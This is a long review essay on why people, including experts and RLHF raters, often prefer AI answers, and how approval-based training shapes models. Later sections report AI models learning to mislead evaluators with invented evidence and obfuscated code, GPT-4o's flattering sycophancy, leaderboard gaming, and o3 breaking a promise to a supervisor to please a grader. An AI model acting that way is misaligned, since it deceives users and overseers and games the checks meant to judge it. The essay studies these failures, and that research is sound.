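If lay readers enjoy AI writing because it is easy, readers with literary training might judge it differently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes with those of 516 general readers who had been to college. Both groups read pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long, in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. In each pair, one of the graduate writers had written one excerpt and an AI had written the other. None of the writers judged their own work.

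In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the second, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. These are the AI's win rates:

| AI excerpts | Better written: experts | Better written: general readers | Closer to the author's style: experts | Closer to the author's style: general readers |
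|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's works | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.)

Experts rated the human excerpts above those from prompted AI on quality, while general readers did the opposite. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08), so they were evidently applying shared standards. Part of what they disliked was cliché. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the higher an excerpt's detector score, the less likely experts were to choose it. The score had little effect on general readers' choices. After the AI was given extra training, the detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts, and experts preferred them too.

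This is limited evidence against Klinge and colleagues, who find it hard to imagine a training method that would stop AI from producing kitsch. The human excerpts were also imitations, so readers never compared the AI's imitation of Han Kang with a passage by Han Kang, and imitating someone else's style can't show whether an AI has anything of its own to say. The excerpts were also short, as were those in a *New York Times* quiz in which, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. FlowingData (2026) points out that such passages don't need to stay coherent for long, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

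Expertise seems to matter less for pictures. Van Hees and colleagues found no significant link between students' experience of art and either their preference for AI pictures or their ability to detect them. In the Astral Codex Ten test, people who called themselves experts in human art were more accurate than those who knew nothing about it (66.9% against 59.0%), but they were just as inclined to believe that a person had made their favourite. This tendency was clearly weaker only among the 63 people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion.

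In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity when judging passages, and often said a passage was "easier to follow". When expert writers learned that they had preferred an AI's text to a person's, some questioned their criteria for good writing and others changed their minds about what AI can do. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

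## Medical and programming answers rated above those of experts

A preference for an AI's medical advice, unlike a preference for a poem, can be mistaken. To detect such mistakes, researchers need to know which answer is correct as well as which one people prefer, but several of the best-known comparisons measured only preference.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify health professionals' credentials. A doctor had replied to each question, and the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Five coauthors, all licensed health professionals, judged the replies blind, with three of them judging each pair.

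The judges preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors', and found the chatbot's replies far more empathetic. They considered accuracy as part of overall quality, but nobody separately checked either set of replies for errors.

The chatbot's replies may have been better. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, said to do so for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that would need urgent care. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply, and many patients would too.

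In another case the judges seem to have valued empathy more than information. Someone who had run into a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. A doctor replied with the warning signs of a serious head injury and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The judges rated the quality of this information slightly higher than that of ChatGPT's reply (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, which they had rated twice as high for empathy.

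### Volunteers and better-prepared experts

The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, the chatbot's win rate fell to 62%. This suggests that length mattered, but it doesn't show what would happen if the lengths were equal, because the longest quarter began at about 62 words and most of the chatbot's replies had more than 168.

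In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit in ten areas. Over 90% of the ratings were favourable in nine areas for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in seven for GPT-5. For Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. Newer models easily beat these replies, but the replies are a weak sample of expert work because a doctor writing a few unpaid sentences to a stranger works differently than in a clinic. The same models could still do worse than a doctor who had time to think.

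Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the experts a fairer chance. They recruited 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and told them they would be competing with ChatGPT. Each expert had a month to respond to nine short descriptions of couples in difficulty, with no word limit. Each half of the group then voted for the best answers from the other half, and the researchers chose the best of several answers by GPT-4. 830 people from across the United States read the winning answers to 18 descriptions, seeing either the therapist's or GPT-4's for each.

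GPT-4 scored 27.7 and the therapists 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35 that covered qualities such as empathy and cultural sensitivity. Hatch and colleagues call this difference large, but readers' beliefs about the author had a much larger effect. Answers they attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT. Readers could barely tell the two apart, judging 56% of the therapists' answers and 49% of GPT-4's to be human (d′ of about 0.18).

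So hurried writing isn't the only reason experts lose. But GPT-4's answers were nearly twice as long as the therapists', and its prompt included instructions to optimise the qualities that readers would rate. Hatch and colleagues didn't adjust the readers' ratings for length, but they did adjust the scores that software gave the 36 answers for qualities such as empathy. GPT-4's advantage in empathy was no longer reliable after they allowed for length and word types, though with so few answers the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. The study also didn't test whether the advice helped, which would require following real couples.

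The titles of papers in leading medical journals were probably also written with some care. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* (Sebo, Nie and Wang, 2026) compared 50 of them from 2000, before language models could have helped write them, with alternatives by GPT-4. Twenty-one researchers, who didn't know that AI was involved, preferred GPT-4's title in 61.8% of 1,049 judgements. They also rated it a better match for the abstract (7.9 out of 10, against 6.7). GPT-4 had an advantage on this measure, because it wrote its titles from the abstracts alone, while the original titles were written for whole papers.

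Experts do sometimes win. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that doctors outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment, although ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long (a median of 186 words, against 77). However, the evaluators recognised almost all of ChatGPT's answers as AI-generated, so the judging wasn't blind in practice, and some evaluators may have marked its answers down for that reason.

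### Medical answers of known accuracy

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested what happens when the AI's answers are poor. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors marked each of GPT-3's answers as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. The researchers classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and the other 44%, which most of the doctors had marked as maybe accurate or inaccurate, as low accuracy.

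Next, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer apiece and said whether each answer was valid. They did not know who had written the answers. The table also gives their average ratings out of 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

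People's ratings of the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that people preferred poor AI answers to a doctor's. It also can't show that they were wrong to rate the two alike, because nobody sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy and some may have been poor too. Six other doctors who rated all the answers blind found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors.

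That result also casts some doubt on the accuracy labels, because the doctors who supplied them knew they were marking an AI's answers. When three of those doctors later rated the HealthTap answers, knowing that doctors had written them, they gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

The comparison between GPT-3's answers is more informative because the same doctors marked both groups in the same way. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct. If the low-accuracy answers count as wrong, it was 87%, only eight percentage points below the share of good answers that people accepted. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.5, meaning that people noticed some difference between good and poor answers, and c was about −1.4, meaning that they were ready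 to call almost any answer valid.

GPT-3's answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' averaged 47, so greater length can't explain why GPT-3 did so well in this study. Clarity may have helped, since readers said they understood GPT-3's answers better and some of the doctors' answers were hard to follow. One, about taping fingers for American football, was a single block of advice full of typos.

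Clear writing can make a weak answer look acceptable. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader with no medical training could easily mistake the vaguer answer for the more careful one.

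Sometimes, though, the AI's answers are more accurate. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots' and experts' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. The chatbots scored higher for accuracy and completeness, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. The researchers chose general questions that a chatbot could reasonably be expected to answer, so we can't tell from this study how chatbots would do on unusual cases.

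### True and false tweets

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) reports an online quiz in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The 220 tweets covered 11 topics, mostly related to health, such as vaccine safety and homeopathy for cancer. Twitter users had written half of them and GPT-3 the other half, at similar lengths. Each tweet counted as true or false according to scientific consensus.

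| Tweets | True tweets judged true | False tweets judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | +0.41 |
| By GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 2.22 | +0.12 |

(The last two columns are rough conversions from the averages that Spitale and colleagues report.)

People believed GPT-3's tweets more often than Twitter users' tweets, whether or not the tweets were true. The gap was 12 percentage points for true tweets but only three for false ones. The gap for false tweets is the worrying one, because people can't have preferred those tweets for being more correct. Overall, people judged GPT-3's tweets more accurately than Twitter users' tweets (87% against 82%), and faster.

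The most natural explanation is that GPT-3 wrote more clearly. People took an average of 29 seconds to assess an accurate tweet by a Twitter user and 21 seconds to assess one by GPT-3. They labeled 63% of the tweets from each source as human, so mistaking GPT-3 for a person doesn't explain their trust in it.

These questions were also easy for many people, who already knew the Earth isn't flat. A reader with no prior opinion about a drug or a piece of code has to rely much more on how the answer sounds.

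### Code that programmers could run

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked its answers against the site's accepted human answers and other sources, such as official documentation, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The code looked right because its syntax was almost always correct. The errors were more often in the logic, or in calls to functions that didn't exist or didn't do what the answer described.

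They then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, up to eight of these questions, each with one answer by a human and one by ChatGPT. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run code or read documentation, but couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. Each programmer got through about five questions, which produced 56 comparisons in total.

The programmers preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. They rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time, less than half the rate for GPT-3's medical answers. Being able to test an answer probably helped, although programmers and members of the public differ in other ways too.

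When the programmers chose ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. The researchers had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT got wrong, so programmers who ignored correctness would have been wrong in about 63% of their choices of ChatGPT. They chose its answer only about 20 times in total, so the difference between 63% and 77% is roughly three choices, which is weak evidence that the errors attracted them. Ten of the 12 programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, but if it had guided their choices of ChatGPT, the figure should have been below 63%.

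Half of the programmers attributed the missed errors to a lack of knowledge, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how familiar the programmers were with a topic and whether they missed errors in it. In a group this small, only a very strong link would have shown up.

### Whether the AI's answer was simply better

The comparisons differ in whether they can rule out the possibility that judges preferred the AI's answer because it was better:

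| Study | Judges | Human work | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 5 health professionals | Volunteer doctors' replies | None | AI preferred, 79% |
| Hatch and colleagues | 830 members of the public | Therapists' best answers | None | AI rated slightly higher |
| Sebo and colleagues | 21 researchers | Published titles | None | AI preferred, 62% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 members of the public | Doctors' replies on a website | Doctors' ratings, for AI answers only | Poor AI answers rated about the same as doctors' |
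| Spitale and colleagues | 697 members of the public | Tweets | Scientific consensus | AI believed slightly more often when false |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | Answers on Stack Overflow | Researchers' checks | Human answers preferred, 65% |

The three studies without ground truth can't rule out that the judges were right to prefer the AI answers. Ayers and colleagues' judges may have been right nearly every time. These studies show that professionals and the public often prefer AI answers, but they don't show that anyone was fooled.

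Spitale and colleagues can rule out the possibility that people rated AI text higher because it was more accurate for false tweets, where the effect was small. Kabir and colleagues can rule it out for the dozen or more times a programmer chose a wrong answer over a correct one, but those were a minority of the choices. Shekar and colleagues show that people accept poor medical answers nearly as readily as good ones, but to show that people preferred a worse answer, they would also have needed to know how accurate the doctors were.

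None of the six studies found that judges usually prefer a wrong AI answer to a careful expert's correct one. There is much stronger evidence that judges often miss errors in AI answers. None of the studies tested the more serious claim by asking people to choose between correct expert answers and wrong AI answers of the same length.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also several generations old now, and a current model would make far fewer of the errors that Kabir and colleagues counted. This reduces the harm even if readers get no better at spotting errors. Suppose readers accept 90% of correct answers and 39% of wrong ones. If 52% of all answers are wrong, as in 2023, about 32% of the answers readers accept will be wrong. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, that figure drops to about 2%.

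The errors that remain may be harder to spot, which would raise the false positive rate. But even if readers accepted 80% of the wrong answers, fewer than 5% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. Someone who trusts a good model will usually be right to do so, but will have little warning when it is wrong.

### Length, structure and tone

The AI answers in these studies tend to have a similar style, whatever their subject. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison with a large online sample, and participants also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality, empathy and trust. The researchers then coded the content of the replies and found that the chatbot's were more structured, validated the patient's feelings more, and often praised the patient for seeking help. They also gave fewer direct orders and seemed less hurried.

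Kabir and colleagues ran word-counting software on 2,000 pairs of programming answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT's answers had more words that the software associates with analytical thinking and confidence, and about a third fewer that express negative emotion. ChatGPT used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", while people wrote "I guess" and more often warned about side effects.

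Seven of the 12 programmers blamed the errors they missed on ChatGPT's thorough, readable answers and on explanations that seemed logical and insightful. Four liked its polite, well-structured language, and one said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". But two others preferred the casual style of the human answers.

References to research can have the same effect. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 129 people rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. Most rated the human text at least as highly as the AI's. Those who preferred the AI's text praised it for citing relevant studies, but the AI had made up the references, and nobody who relied on them seems to have looked one up.

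These habits made sense before language models, when a long, orderly answer with references took effort and people who made that effort often knew the subject. An AI can easily produce the same features whether or not its answer is right. Length may still be of some use as a cue. In Kabir and colleagues' data, ChatGPT padded 83% of its answers to older questions, against 71% for new ones, and 84% of its answers to more popular questions, against 72% for unpopular ones. It was also right more often on the older and more popular questions. The researchers suggest that it had seen more about these topics in training. If so, padding was some indication that ChatGPT was familiar with the topic.

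In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of length by changing how long answers were while keeping everything else the same. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions and trivia, so the correct answers were known. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

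In the main experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The stated confidence also varied between "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". Different participants saw the same question with different combinations of length and confidence, but the answer stayed the same, so a longer or more confident explanation didn't make it more likely to be correct.

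Participants trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and they found moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

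Even a correct answer could come with a bad explanation. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but one version gave a confident but false reason, that velocity is "conserved in collisions". The conserved quantity is momentum, but a participant who didn't know physics would have seen a confident explanation that used the right vocabulary.

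Confident wording also had a strong effect. Unlike length, it could be a useful cue if models used it only when they were likely to be right. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer was a partial guide to whether the answer was right, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the model's ordinary explanations told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 0.6, so most of that information did not reach them.

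They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, partly because Steyvers and colleagues had picked an unusually large number of questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so anyone who expected it to do as well as usual would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, since explanations of every length went with the same questions.

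People can be just as overconfident about evidence that doesn't come from a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with the help of AI explanations, retrieved passages of evidence, or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdict was wrong. Those who saw only AI explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong.

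Training that rewards length and confidence would make these cues even less reliable, but developers can also make confident wording more informative. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in their data where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases, people were better at telling which answers were right. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to give their own answer, this didn't help them answer correctly, because most didn't know enough about the subject to find the right answer when they doubted the model's.

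## Raters who train language models by their approval

In RLHF, developers record which answers people approve of and train the model to write more answers like them. A rater who mistakenly approves a wrong answer can therefore change the model, unlike a patient who believes a chatbot's wrong answer.

### From choices to a score

The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and can also turn the results of matches into a ranking of players:

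P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number, here A's score minus B's, into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%.

Without a limit, training could push the language model toward strange text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting version. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The larger β is, the more extra reward the model needs to make up for the same amount of drift.

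A moderate preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Suppose raters pick an imitation over the genuine article 73% of the time, as judges did when they compared GPT-4.5 with real people. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the imitation higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Training then shifts the model's output towards imitations. Each further bit of output gains 0.99 in reward but costs β times the rise so far in the log-odds of an imitation (the logarithm of the odds). The best trade-off comes where gain and cost are equal:

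new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of an imitation by about 7, and with β = 0.1 by about 21,000. If a tenth of the starting model's answers were imitations, imitations would make up 45% of the trained model's answers in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second. In practice, training usually stops earlier and answers differ in many ways at once, so these numbers are only illustrative. But even if raters chose the genuine article more than a quarter of the time, the trained model could almost never produce it.

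Raters also make careless mistakes, which do much less damage. Suppose they can recognise the right answer, but pick at random in two comparisons out of five because they are tired. They will still choose the right answer 80% of the time. The reward model will score right answers higher, and training will still push the language model in the right direction, though less strongly. Collecting more comparisons also makes the reward model's estimate more precise.

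When raters share a mistake, collecting more of their choices only confirms that the imitation scores higher. Taking a majority vote makes the mistake more common. If each of five raters independently has a 73% chance of picking the imitation, the majority will pick it 87% of the time. Measuring agreement among raters won't reveal the mistake either, because they agree on it. Like the judge of profiles whose habits never change, the reward model keeps rewarding the same cue until the developer collects new choices.

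### More approval without more right answers

By 2023, researchers had found signs that raters share some mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites Hosking and colleagues for evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and Sharma and colleagues for evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people or agree with them. But in their tests on people, Sharma and colleagues told the model to deceive the participants, so it remained unclear whether ordinary training would make a model more misleading.

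Wen and colleagues distinguished three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the training reward is the score from an automatic stand-in for that person. RLHF directly raises only the training reward, and developers hope the other two will rise too.

The experiment had two tasks. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, like the lone AI adviser in consultancy. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had a ground truth. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, all of which a correct program had to pass.

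For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model with each of two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

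The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers from Upwork, a website for freelancers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process), so few people could have read one in full. Ten students who knew Python evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after RLHF. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

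| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the trained model's errors were more convincing on the same questions. After the first kind of training, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time about questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

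Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used up their three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers also became more likely to approve a wrong answer with complete confidence.

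Wen and colleagues read the answers to see what had changed. Both reading models invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument could switch from one answer to the other. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and made subtler errors about cause and effect. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics "indicate that the answer is correct."

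The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. It also wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's passed 58%. Evaluators easily found the starting model's error because it was in a short separate function, but the trained model's program passed every test they wrote.

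### Whether the reading task was a fair test

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training on the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The answering model received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. When the critics had GPT-4o check these openings, it classified more than 86% as lacking enough information to settle the questions.

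So the reward model couldn't identify the right answer, and usually the language model couldn't either. Training could only make the argument sound better. The critics repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, to more than 70%. When they hid most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose. In their rerun of the original set-up it had fallen, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation.

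The original researchers reply that they meant the reward to be flawed. They argue that raters in a hurry can't check long documents either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They also point out that they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

The critics didn't repeat the tests with people, so the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers still stands. The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce a model that has this effect. Raters do sometimes judge claims they can't check, but a developer would normally at least let the model read the passage it has to answer questions about. The reading result is best taken as an extreme case, in which approval depends almost entirely on how persuasive an answer is.

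The programming result has held up better. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The critics didn't rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. However, the training reward came from two simple tests, so the result shows what happens when a model trains against a weak check. A model trained on people's approval may or may not respond the same way.

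Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

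OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

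The weights matter because the signals add up. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1 higher on users' approval. If users' approval has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 0.2. If the weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.)

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the model was good, because the test relied on much the same kind of approval as the training. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release,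 even when user tests look good.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no figures. The update combined several changes, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button. Unlike paid raters, the people pressing that button were judging answers about their own lives. Someone who enjoys hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant really does prefer that answer at the time, but might well change their mind after seeing how the plan turns out. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update.

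### What public votes reward

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model, not each answer, and ranks the models by score. Voters' tastes can affect models because developers advertise their rank and use the votes as training data.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) analysed 10,000 of these conversations from the summer of 2024. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and these judgements were compared with the votes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no link, neat formatting scored 0.17, wordiness 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. Voters tended to favour answers that Gemini judged more correct, but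 the link with formatting was stronger.

Experts had these preferences too, but less strongly. In another dataset, where experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs, wordiness scored about 0.31 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38 on the same pairs, so replacing the human raters with that model would not have removed the preference for long answers.

A ranking can try to correct for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran Chatbot Arena (now Arena), reports that controlling for length and formatting changed models' ranks. The formula gives the difference in length between two answers its own score, as if it were another competitor, and does the same for headings, bold text and lists. The models' scores should then reflect what voters liked apart from these features.

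It is less clear that the corrected ranking is better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. After controlling for the models that wrote the answers and other features of style, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. Varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect, and length a smaller one. The link with bold text nearly vanished in conversations where the user had written more than once before voting, though those users may have differed in other ways.

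These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all of them moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what models can do. Across the 38 models on both lists, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. Good models may tend to format their answers well, in which case adjusting for formatting also removes some information about quality. Settling this would take an experiment that varies an answer's formatting but not its content.

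A developer can also build a model to please the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions on the same prompts. In almost every pair of responses, the entered version was wordier and more enthusiastic and used more bold text. The public version was more formal and followed formatting instructions somewhat better.

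Critics of the site have argued that large companies can test dozens of private versions on voters and publish only the best score. Willison calls this a classic example of gaming a leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points to a rating, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. By the usual conversion, an 11-point gain raises an even chance of winning to about 52%.

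That reply covers versions that got lucky in testing, but not versions that scored well because voters like their style, since new voters will probably like it too. Jakesch and colleagues' selected profiles did well with new judges for the same reason.

### Training towards the grader

Besides changing the style of a model's answers, training on approval could teach the model to work out what the grader wants and aim for that, whatever its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

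The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

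The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

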